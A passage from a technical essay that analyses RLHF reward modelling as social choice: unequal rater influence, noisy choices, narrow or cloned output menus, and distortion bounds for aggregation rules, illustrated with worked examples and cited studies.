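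The citizens' choices produce the right answer here because each rater weighed the majority's gains against the minority's before choosing. The reward model then averages their conclusions instead of adding up gains to individuals, so its score is evidence about social welfare only if the raters understand other people's lives well enough to judge. A student from a rich family may not know what the Pell Grant is worth to someone who depends on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people most directly affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. If most raters overlook a certain kind of discrimination, adding more raters like them will only make the reward model more confident in the same mistake.

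### When developers want judgements of quality

Developers can reply that they never meant to measure welfare. They ask raters which answer is more truthful, harmless or helpful so that the model can learn to meet those standards, using the raters' choices as examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this describes RLHF better than the usual claim that it matches models to human preferences. On this view, how strongly a rater feels is irrelevant; if she is marking arithmetic, for example, her answer shouldn't count for more because she cares more about numbers.

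How to combine such judgements depends on why they matter. Coyne considers raters who only extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. The developer can treat disagreement as error and overrule a rater who gets something wrong. Other raters provide evidence. If they are judging a fact, the majority is a sensible guide, provided that raters are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, it needs the percentage on each side, which is lost when only the majority's view is kept.

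Raters may instead have some authority to decide how the model should behave. Coyne thinks a single rater has none, but a representative group might have some if the developer agrees to be guided by it. The raters' votes would then count because of whom they represent, even if nobody could show that they had found the correct answer. This could justify the result as an election justifies a government, but it wouldn't show that the result produces the most well-being. The developer would also have to choose raters quite differently than if it wanted experts or reliable assistants.

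The reply works well for arithmetic, but helpfulness is harder to separate from welfare, because an answer has to be helpful to someone. When the company asked its customers which answer was more helpful, most truthfully chose A. The company could instead ask raters what a good adviser would tell a student without knowing the student's income, and they might then choose B. But by choosing that standard, the company would already have decided how much the low-income student's gain should count against everyone else's inconvenience.

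## Do raters have equal budgets?

Some raters will influence the reward model more than others, whatever question the developer asks them. Raters don't bid money, so their budget is their influence over the scores. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that training on pooled choices has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as a lottery that picks, for each prompt, one of the raters who judged it and has the model answer as she would. A rater's chance of being picked is her share of the comparisons for that prompt.

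The proof assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features and that users ask the same mix of questions that the raters judged. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, but the lottery still helps to show that a rater's influence depends on whether the developer recruits her, how many comparisons she answers, how much she can express in each answer, and how consistently she answers.

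### Who gets to rate

Anyone the developer doesn't recruit has a budget of zero. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia. Recent research datasets draw on many more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle personal information, 599 people from more than 20 countries compared answers. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, includes people in 33 countries that such projects usually neglect. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements still come from a very small pool of raters, sometimes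 within the developer's organisation.

A larger pool of raters reduces the role of chance. If 15% of a company's users need the Pell Grant and the company picks 40 raters at random, there is about a 13% chance that three or fewer of them need it, which would give the group half its proper influence or less. With 3,603 random raters, a shortfall that large is practically impossible.

A larger pool doesn't correct the bias in how a developer recruits its raters, though. Raters have signed up for this kind of work and think the pay is worth their time, so different wages attract different people. The company that hired Community Alignment's raters paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, while *PrivacyAlign* paid £10. Community Alignment's five countries also contain only about a quarter of the world's population.

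People with no budget can still do well if the raters include enough people like them. In the college example, answer A would lead by 0.5 in reward if the company recruited none of the students who need the grant, compared with 0.13 if the pool were representative. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest choosing raters with the methods used to make citizens' assemblies representative, or letting the people affected by a model vote for their representatives. Budgets are more unequal at this stage than at any later one, because most people affected by a model have none. The inequality is also relatively easy to detect, since a developer can compare its raters with its users by country, language and income.

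### How many comparisons each rater supplies

In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, but one rater completed 249 conversations. If those conversations were of typical length, that rater had almost ten times the median rater's influence. *PrivacyAlign* prevented such differences by limiting each rater to one submission of six samples.

Standard training counts every comparison equally, so people who answer more questions have more influence. Someone who answers 600 questions has in effect cast 600 ballots. Conitzer and colleagues point out that online voters may also try to gain influence by taking part under several accounts.

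The differences could be even larger when a company learns from the ratings that users give inside its product, because frequent users have more chances to rate. Suppose the students who need the grant use the chatbot half as often as the others, and everyone rates the same fraction of answers. Answer A's share of choices then rises from 53.2% to 57.3%, and its lead in reward rises from 0.13 to 0.30. If those students instead each supplied about 44% more comparisons than the others, A and B would tie. If they supplied more than that, B, which has the higher average utility, would win.

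Equal numbers of comparisons give people equal influence, but they don't necessarily give the best result, because the students who need the grant have more at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine this more generally by asking how total welfare would change if training gave slightly more weight to one rater's answer to one question. Where standard training settles, these effects average zero across the data, but some are positive and others negative. If the weights maximised welfare, all of them would be zero. A developer that could choose a separate weight for each rater on each prompt could reproduce any weighted sum of the raters' utilities, but it would first have to decide which sum it wanted.

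Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment raters and simulated pooled training on them. Some raters would have done worse under the resulting model than under one that picked between answers at random. The estimates of how much one rater's participation helped or harmed another were less reliable. When the researchers calculated these estimates separately from random halves of each rater's answers, the two sets had a correlation of only 0.39. We know from the theory that training weights move welfare between people, but we can't yet reliably estimate who gains from whose participation.

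A developer that records who gave each answer can correct for some raters answering more than others by dividing each answer's weight by the number of answers its rater gave. Outsiders often can't check whether it has done so. Coyne found that developers' technical reports often omit some or all of the reasoning behind such choices. Even public datasets can hide individual raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2 at first gave only the average of five raters' scores and added the individual scores later. For outsiders to check a commercial model, its developer would have to publish at least how many comparisons each rater supplied and how much of the feedback came from users of the product.

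### One choice per comparison

Each rater makes one choice per comparison, and every choice counts equally in the data. This is closer to the equal rations that Weitzman compared with a market than to an equal budget, because a rater can't give up influence on questions she cares little about to gain more on one that matters to her.

Suppose a student who needs the grant judges ten pairs of answers. In nine, she mildly prefers one tone to another, with a strength of 0.5. The tenth is about whether to mention the grant, and her preference has a strength of 4. The table compares her influence on that question under different assumptions.

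| How she expresses her preferences | Influence on the grant question, relative to each question about tone |
|---|---|
| She divides quadratic voting credits among the ten questions | 8 times |
| She makes one choice per pair and sometimes picks the answer she likes less | 3.9 times |
| She makes one choice per pair and always picks the answer she prefers | The same |

The middle row uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Her choices give some information about how strong her preferences are, but only because she makes more mistakes when she cares less. If she never made mistakes, the developer could not tell that the grant mattered more to her than the tone.

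*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends combining comparisons with other kinds of feedback, such as numerical ratings, because a choice between two answers hides finer differences. But ratings have no budget, so people can exaggerate freely. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If she gives it a 3, the average is 5. If she gives it a 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. The median would remove this incentive, but it would stay at 6 whether she disliked the answer slightly or hated it.

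A developer could instead give each rater a fixed number of points to divide among her comparisons. Like voting credits, this would underweight people who have more at stake overall. Single choices treat raters equally, but they let raters express very little about their valuations.

### How consistently raters answer

A rater's influence also depends on how steady her choices are. To include this in the Bradley-Terry formula, let *d* be the strength of her own preference for A over B and *s* her noise, meaning how erratically she chooses. Then

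*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*s*))

Suppose two raters answer the same number of comparisons between A and B. The first prefers A by 2 and the second prefers B by 2, so A and B have the same total utility. But if the second rater's choices are noisier, the pooled choices favour A, because she picks her preferred option less consistently.

| Unsteady rater's noise | How often she chooses B | Pooled share choosing A |
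|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 57% |
| 4 | 62% | 63% |
| 16 | 53% | 67% |

A rater whose noise is 4 would have to care four times as much as the steady rater, or answer about three times as many comparisons, to produce a tie.

Collecting more choices wouldn't reveal the problem. A preference of 2 with a noise of 4 makes each choice exactly as likely as a preference of 0.5 with a noise of 1, because the formula depends only on *d*/*s*. Even if the developer fitted separate scores for each rater and added them up, the total would be Σ *dᵢ*/*sᵢ*, which weights each rater's preference by 1/*sᵢ*.

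Some economists defend very similar weights. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) develop Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest noticeable change as a common unit. A coffee drinker can't taste one extra grain of sugar, but can taste a spoonful. Psychologists often define the just noticeable difference as the smallest change a person detects 75% of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa divide each person's utility by this threshold before adding the results.

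Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater chooses the answer she prefers 75% of the time when *d* = *s* × log 3, or about 1.1*s*, so her threshold is proportional to her noise. In the example, a preference of 2 equals 1.8 thresholds for the steady rater, but less than half a threshold for a rater with a noise of 4. This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, since Argenziano and Gilboa write about consumers and markets, not raters.

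They support their weights with a theorem. Suppose a policy changes only what Rosa has. They require society to prefer the change if Rosa notices an improvement, and to be indifferent if she can't tell the difference. A change at Rosa's threshold must then also be at society's threshold, and the same is true for Edward. One threshold step for Rosa therefore counts as much as one for Edward. For changes made up of whole steps, social welfare is a sum of *uᵢ*/*δᵢ*, where *δᵢ* is person *i*'s threshold. In one of their examples, two colleagues want the same parking space, and one of them uses a wheelchair. He would notice obstacles that the other would not, so he gets the space under their rule, as most people would want.

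The case for such weights is much weaker when they come from noise in raters' choices. The man in the wheelchair notices more because more is at stake for him. A rater may choose erratically because she is tired, is reading in her second language or has to work quickly, but none of these makes the Pell Grant worth less to her if she needs it.

Argenziano and Gilboa see a problem with their rule even among consumers. If a fine wine and an ordinary one must be divided between a connoisseur and someone who can barely taste the difference, the rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur, who probably developed her palate by drinking good wine in the past. Similarly, raters who become steadier with months of paid practice would gain more influence than newcomers. Conitzer and colleagues consider giving more weight to experienced raters, which may be sensible for judgements of fact. But a developer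 should decide openly whether to do so instead of leaving it to the formula.

Raters can also make themselves look steadier than they are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when choices are noisy, any rater can gain by answering as if her preferences were stronger. If the unsteady rater chose B every time, A's pooled share would fall from 63% to 44%. This incentive disappears if everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, but then their choices don't show how strongly they feel.

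### Evidence on inconsistent raters

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent raters are in two datasets that use 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. The researchers paired very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of the 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

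In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference to report. In 14 others, they thought the rater had decided on the spot, based on whichever consideration came to mind first. Scores also changed with wording. One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

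If people without a preference choose at random, they pull the pooled share towards 50% but don't change which output wins. Inconsistency matters more when it correlates with opinion, as it did in PluriHarms. The more consistent raters scored prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the less consistent ones did. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a developer couldn't easily use them to predict who would be inconsistent.

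Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters also scored prompts instead of comparing them in pairs, and averaging scores doesn't reduce an erratic rater's weight the way the Bradley-Terry model does. But if they had compared pairs, the model would probably have given more weight to the steadier raters, and so to a stricter view of harm.

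A consistent rater may not be answering the question the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will look reliable, even if the developer also wanted her to consider emotional support. Filtering out inconsistent raters would keep her answers and remove those of people who find the questions difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

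Consistency is the hardest part of a rater's budget to check. The most widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so researchers usually can't measure how consistent the raters were. Repeating questions would help, but it wouldn't show whether a rater is inconsistent because she doesn't mind which answer wins or because she is reading too fast.

### Bidding money for a model's outputs

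Some researchers have proposed auctions in which people pay for influence over what a model writes. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues design one for advertisers who share a single AI-written advertisement. Each advertiser has its own language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. One rule in the paper averages these probabilities, weighted by the advertisers' bids.

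Suppose the town used this rule for a public chatbot, and Rosa and Edward wanted opposite answers from it to a question about the budget. They care equally about the answer, but a dollar is worth five times as much to Rosa. So if Edward bids $10, she bids $2, and the chatbot gives his answer 83% of the time.

Money bids, like quadratic voting with dollars, would reflect how much people have at stake, but they would also bring back the effect of unequal incomes. Argenziano and Gilboa describe the weights behind a competitive market as "one dollar one vote". That may be acceptable when companies divide an advertisement, but if money bids decided a model's values, Edward would have five times Rosa's influence on a question that matters equally to both.

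## Do raters have equal access to alternatives?

Even raters with equal influence can choose only among the outputs that a developer shows them. The model that writes the outputs and the developer who pairs them determine a rater's alternatives, as the ferry did for Maya and Noor. The selection of outputs can determine which one gets the highest score. It can also leave some raters with no output they want, while others find their favourite.

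### How an extra output changes the winner

In the earlier example with three answers, 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Raters saw every pair equally often, and B got the highest score because it won 70% of its comparisons, while A won 60%. If raters see only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two. Adding C helps B because every rater picks B over C, while only 60% pick A over C.

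How often each pair appears also matters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model brings its predictions as close as possible to raters' actual choices, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. The weights would make no difference if some set of scores predicted every pair correctly, but no set does here. Raters choose A over B exactly as often as they choose A over C, which would require B and C to have equal scores, yet every rater prefers B to C. The fit is therefore a compromise that gives the most weight to the most common pairs. If A and B appear together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A gets a higher score than B.

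Developers usually get their pairs by sampling answers from a model, so the frequencies depend on what the model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for this case: an output's score follows its average share of wins against outputs drawn from the model. Suppose the model writes C in a fraction *c* of its answers. If we treat a comparison between two identical answers as a tie, A's average share of wins minus B's is

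0.1 − 0.5*c*

however the model divides the rest of its answers between A and B. So A gets the higher score if the model writes C less than a fifth of the time, and B does if it writes C more often. No rater likes C best, but it decides the contest between the other two, much as the swimming pool did between the workshop and the playground.

Neither menu is neutral, and a developer can't tell from the rankings alone which one to use. With the utilities in the earlier example, A was by far the better answer, so the menu without C gave the right result. But the same rankings would also fit a population in which the 40% had far more at stake, and then the menu with C would give the right result.

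### Near-copies of an output

C comes directly after B in both rankings, so it could be a padded version of B. Voting theorists call B and C clones because every voter ranks them next to each other. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding a clone should not change the result of a vote, but the Borda count fails this requirement. The table shows how different additions change the winner if raters see every pair equally often.

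| Outputs that raters compare | A's share of wins | B's share of wins | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | A |
| A, B and one clumsier B | 60% | 70% | B |
| A, B and a clumsier version of each | 73% | 60% | A |
| A, B, one clumsier A and three clumsier Bs | 68% | 76% | B |
| A, B, one clumsier B and three exact copies of A | 54% | 52% | A |

Anyone who can add text to the pool could therefore promote an answer by adding worse versions of it. Copies also appear unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model tends to express the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions in the data depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people want. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle.

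Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to near-copies. They also demonstrate this using descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original set gave romance the highest average score. When the researchers added near-copies to the set, art scored highest. They present this as one case in which near-copies change the result, and don't claim to know how common it is in real data.

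Their remedy gives each output a weight equal to the share of all possible outputs that are closer to it than to any other output in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights. In one example, the possible outputs form a square and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third corner reduces that corner's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The corner and its copy together therefore have only slightly more weight than the corner had alone, rather than twice as much. In the Paris test, the weighted scores stayed roughly the same after the researchers added copies.

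This works only as well as the measure of closeness. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer still has to choose how to represent texts as points and how to measure the distance between them. For example, "You should stop taking this medicine" and "You should not stop taking this medicine" are close in wording but opposite in meaning. The proof also assumes that raters value similar outputs similarly, so it doesn't show that C's effect is removed when every rater can tell C from B and prefers B.

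Other rules respond to copies differently. A maximal lottery picks outputs at random, with probabilities chosen so that raters wouldn't, on average, prefer any other lottery's results. In the example it always picks A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Exact copies don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can, however close they are. In a vote where everyone names one favourite, copies hurt the answer they resemble. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) constructs cases in which nearly all voters want the same thing but divide their votes among copies of it. For example, if 98 of 100 voters each chose a different copy, another option could win with two votes.

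Ge and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. One of their rules finds the option with the most of each feature and holds a vote among only those options, so copies can't fill the ballot. The rule guarantees a minimum share of the best achievable total utility, and that share doesn't shrink as copies are added. But it can shrink with the cube of the number of features, so the rule guarantees little when a developer describes text by hundreds of them.

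### Menus that leave out what people want

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a rater who wants a religious reply sees only secular ones, she has to pick the one she dislikes least. Her choice is then recorded as a preference for that reply, just like the choice of a rater who found exactly what he wanted.

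*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which gives this example, also measures how narrow ordinary menus are. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Three of the four came from a set that the researchers had hand-picked to express different values. Most sets contrasted traditional values with secular ones, or security with self-expression, and included a balanced answer. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used another model to classify the replies.

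The models' replies in English were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side. 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range, and the other 59% were more traditional or more concerned with security than any model's average. This may overstate the difference in values, because someone who answered at random would tend to score near the middle, which is also outside the models' range.

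The survey's evidence about menus doesn't have this weakness. Raters usually see at most four answers at a time. When a model wrote four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. When the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They also tested whether training could succeed with narrow menus. A simulated rater chose the answer from each menu that was closest to a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained language models on its choices. A judge then decided whether the trained or the original model's answer was closer to that value. With ordinary menus, the trained models did little better than chance. With diverse menus, fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons. The simulated rater applied the same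 standard each time, so the difference came from the menus. Using 21 models to write the ordinary answers didn't solve the problem, because the models tended to write the same kinds of answer.

Menus can also leave out ways of responding. One participant in PRISM complained that a chatbot "was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". If none of the outputs asks a question, a rater can't express this complaint by choosing between them. A rater who thinks the model should have refused has the same problem if none of the outputs is a refusal. The five-country survey varied the values that answers expressed, not whether the model refused or asked for more information, so it doesn't show how often people would have chosen either.

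A reward model can still score a kind of output that no rater has seen, but only by extrapolating from outputs that raters have seen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of questions on professional topics that always get formal answers. If raters never see an informal answer to such a question, their choices can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the tone.

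### Language, knowledge and time

Raters who work in different languages can get different sets of replies to choose from, even if the prompts are the same. In the five-country survey, models writing in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values than they did in English, and some models writing in Hindi moved towards tradition and security. A religious rater may therefore find a reply she likes in Hindi but not in English.

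A model's answers may also be less accurate or less fluent in some languages. The survey didn't measure this difference, and professional translators removed it for participants by preparing the answers they chose from. That was a sensible way to compare people's values, but a rater in ordinary training sees whatever the model writes in her language.

Pairwise choices couldn't reveal such a gap. Suppose an English-speaking rater chooses between a good answer and an excellent one, while a Hindi-speaking rater chooses between two poor ones. Each choice shows only which answer is better. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the answers offered were good or bad overall. To find out, a developer would have to ask raters something else, such as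 whether either answer was good enough to use.

Two raters can read the same text and still have unequal access to the alternatives, because one knows more than the other. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a medicine, and the wrong answer is better written. Only the nurses among the raters know that the wrong dose is dangerous. They all choose the right answer, but 60% of the other raters choose the wrong one. The right answer then gets a majority only if nurses make up more than a sixth of the raters.

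A rater who has to hurry may be unable to check a claim, much like one who lacks the knowledge to do so. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but their data show how consistently people answered, not how much they knew or how long they had. Community Alignment's raters had training and attention tests, which can catch carelessness but not unfamiliarity with medicine or law. These studies give good reasons to expect this kind of unequal access, but they don't estimate how much it changes a reward model.

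### When several answers are acceptable

Forced choices also create a problem when a menu offers more than one answer that a rater would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia, using questions about religion, language, work and politics that people might judge differently depending on their backgrounds. One of its examples is when the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on what the person asking means.

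Three language models each wrote one answer to every prompt. Twenty participants judged whether the answers were acceptable in the Malaysian context, with three people assigned to each of 107 prompts. They could accept any number of the answers, including none, and gave a short reason for each decision.

| Number of answers accepted | Share of the 321 decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| One | 28.0% |
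| Two | 43.6% |
| All three | 26.5% |

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more answers each had majority support (acceptance by at least two of the three participants, though not necessarily the same two for each answer). A developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer to one of these prompts would have discarded another that a majority accepted. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted a practical answer about the workplace, and two also accepted one about the language's place in national identity.

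The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted answers and doesn't by itself show that they agreed about particular ones. They accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If each judgement had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that participants had considered what they accepted, though the paper quotes only some of them.

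Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create the agreement it appears to measure. Their study makes this plausible but doesn't test it directly, because no comparison group had to pick a single answer. A participant who accepted two answers may still have preferred one, but if she considered them equally good, a forced choice would record a preference she didn't have.

Such choices can have large effects if something irrelevant influences them. Suppose raters have no preference between the answers 1957 and 1963, but 55% pick 1957 because that answer is longer. Its score is then higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the two answers start out equally likely and *β* is 30, as in the earlier example of strong training, the model will answer 1957 more than 99% of the time.

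Letting raters say that both answers are fine, that neither is, or that they don't know would avoid some of these false preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that survey answers change dramatically when "don't know" becomes an option. A developer would still have to decide how to count these replies. For example, treating "both are fine" and "neither is" as ties would hide whether the rater had good answers to choose from.

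### What random assignment can equalise

Developers can reply that assigning prompts and pairs of outputs to raters at random would make access equal. Every rater then draws from the same pool, so no group gets a worse selection on average.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a chatbot that learns from people who write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about specialised topics, get answers full of technical terms, and like them. Other users rarely ask such questions, so the data contain little about their opinion of technical answers. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that everyone wants technical answers to specialised questions. If both groups had judged the same random selection of prompts, and the developer had recorded each rater's group, it could have seen that the groups disagreed.

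The menus are equal only on average, and small groups of raters can miss the people who know most about a question. If a fifth of all raters come from Sabah and Sarawak, a random group of three will include none of them about half the time, and a random group of ten will include none 11% of the time. Chua and colleagues assigned their prompts at random and acknowledge that some regional questions may have gone to people without the relevant background. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts, so such gaps are less likely for those prompts.

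Raters can also undo random assignment by skipping questions. *Hidden Consensus* let participants skip prompts that made them uncomfortable, and removed any prompt without three complete sets of judgements. If members of a religious minority skip questions about their religion more often than others do, fewer of their opinions will remain. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) identifies such selective gaps as a source of bias in preference data.

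Random assignment also doesn't give raters equal experience of the options. A doctor and a patient may see the same two answers about a rare disease, but only the doctor may know what following each would involve. Random assignment could widen this gap, because someone who writes her own question at least knows why she is asking it. Raters may also undervalue a chatbot that asks questions back if they have never used one, as Noor might undervalue the bridge before she has tried the ferry.

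Most importantly, random assignment can't supply an output that isn't in the pool. If the pool contains only secular replies to grief, religious and secular raters will have the same options but very unequal chances of finding what they want. Asking a model for more diverse answers can fill some of these gaps, as it did in the five-country study. But the developer then has to decide how many answers of each kind to include, and that number can change which of the other answers wins, as the example of A, B and C shows.

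## Can a different aggregation rule make up for the missing conditions?

A developer that can't give raters equal influence, or show each of them an output they want, could still change how it combines their choices. Voting theorists have studied many rules for this, and some avoid the faults of the Borda count. But a rule that uses the same choices lacks the same information, which limits how much it can improve on RLHF.

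### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion measures how much utility a rule can lose because of these gaps. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any output could achieve to the average utility of the output the rule picks. A distortion of 2 means that the rule can lose half of the achievable utility. Suppose each student in the college example gets no utility from the answer she likes less. Average utility is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for answer A and 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 for answer B, so the ratio is about 1.4 for a rule that picks A.

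Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large this factor can get. They assume that every rater's utility for every output lies between 0 and 1. Raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by a number *η*. This number is the same for everyone and sets how reliably raters choose the output they prefer. If each rater judges only one pair and there are many outputs, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

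*η* / (4*g*)

where *g* is how far the strongest possible preference moves a rater's choice from 50%. The formula compares two rates. When a rater is nearly indifferent, a unit of utility moves her choice by *η*/4, but the strongest preference, which is a whole unit, moves it by only *g*. So a weak preference can count for *η*/(4*g*) times as much, per unit, as a strong one.

Suppose *η* is 4, and 9.4% of raters get a utility of 1 from one special output and 0 from any other. The rest get 0 from the special output and 0.05 from any other. Every comparison then splits evenly, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The special output has an average utility of 0.094 and the others have 0.045, but the data don't show which output is special. With many outputs, any rule will usually fail to choose it and lose about half of the achievable utility.

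Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit. It trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model. For a single prompt, the result is a maximal lottery, the rule that kept choosing A when exact copies of outputs were added to the pool. Let *N* be the trained model's average utility and *M* the highest achievable average utility. The choice formula implies that the trained model's share of wins against the best model exceeds 50% by at most (*η*/4)*N* − *gM*. Since the trained model wins at least half of these comparisons, this bound can't be negative, so *M*/*N* is at most *η*/(4*g*).

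Gölz and colleagues also prove an upper bound for RLHF, which is the square of this number if nothing limits how far training can move the model.

| *η* | How often a rater picks an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds grow without limit as choices become more reliable, because raters' mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel. For large *η*, RLHF's distortion is at least about *η*, which is twice that of Nash learning.

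RLHF can do far worse when the developer limits how far training moves the model, as developers usually do. Suppose *η* is 10 and the data contain three answers. Nearly every rater gets a utility of 1 from an excellent answer, 0.1 from a mediocre one and 0 from a strange one. One rater in 1,000 gets 1 from the strange answer and 0 from the others. If the excellent answer appears 2,000 times as often as each of the others, they are compared almost entirely with it. Raters prefer the strange answer in 0.10% of those comparisons and the mediocre one in 0.06%, so the strange one gets the higher score. This would be harmless if the model could learn to write the excellent answer. But if the original model almost never writes it and the limit prevents training from changing that, training will favour the strange answer over the mediocre one, even though its average utility is only a hundredth as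 high.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this gap can grow exponentially with *η*, and that it has no limit if particular outputs are paired unusually often in the data. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits the same kind of scores to users' choices and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning's guarantee doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, so it fixes one problem with raters' access to alternatives. It can't supply an output that is missing from the pool or correct for unequal stakes. In the college example, A wins 53.2% of choices, so Nash learning picks A too. If the students who need the grant had a stake of 20 instead of 4, it would still pick A, even though A's average utility would be a seventh of B's.

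### What the bounds assume about people's scales

Keeping utilities between 0 and 1 is a weaker assumption than rescaling everyone's utilities to fill that range, because a rater who hardly cares can have utilities of 0 and 0.05. But a utility of 1 must mean the same amount of well-being for everyone, and nobody can have more than that at stake. To fit a stake of 20 into this range, we have to divide everyone's utilities by 20 and raise *η* to 20 to keep their choices the same. The guarantee then weakens from 2.07 to 10. A developer can therefore use the bound to work out how much welfare a rule can lose only if they already know the size of the largest stakes.

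Distortion, unlike a comparison of sums, also depends on where zero is set. In the example with the special output, suppose we add 1 to everyone's value for every output, then halve the results to keep them below 1. Halving only changes the units, so the special output is still better by the same amount of well-being, but the ratio falls from 2.07 to about 1.05. A low ratio may therefore only mean that the analyst has set zero at a very bad outcome.

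In their bounds for linear utilities, Ge and colleagues instead require each rater's weights on an output's features to add up to one, which they describe as giving voters equal influence. Without a limit of this kind, one rater with a very large stake could outweigh everyone else, and a rule that uses only rankings couldn't detect this. They also assume that raters rank outputs truthfully and without mistakes, so the rankings don't show how strongly raters feel.

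With *m* features, the best rule that may pick outputs at random has a distortion that grows as √*m*. If the rule has no access to the features, Ge and colleagues can guarantee that distortion grows no faster than in proportion to *m*. If a rule always picks a single winner, its distortion grows at least as fast as *m*². Developers often describe text by thousands of features, so even distortion that grows as √*m* allows large losses.

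### Rules that use the same choices differently

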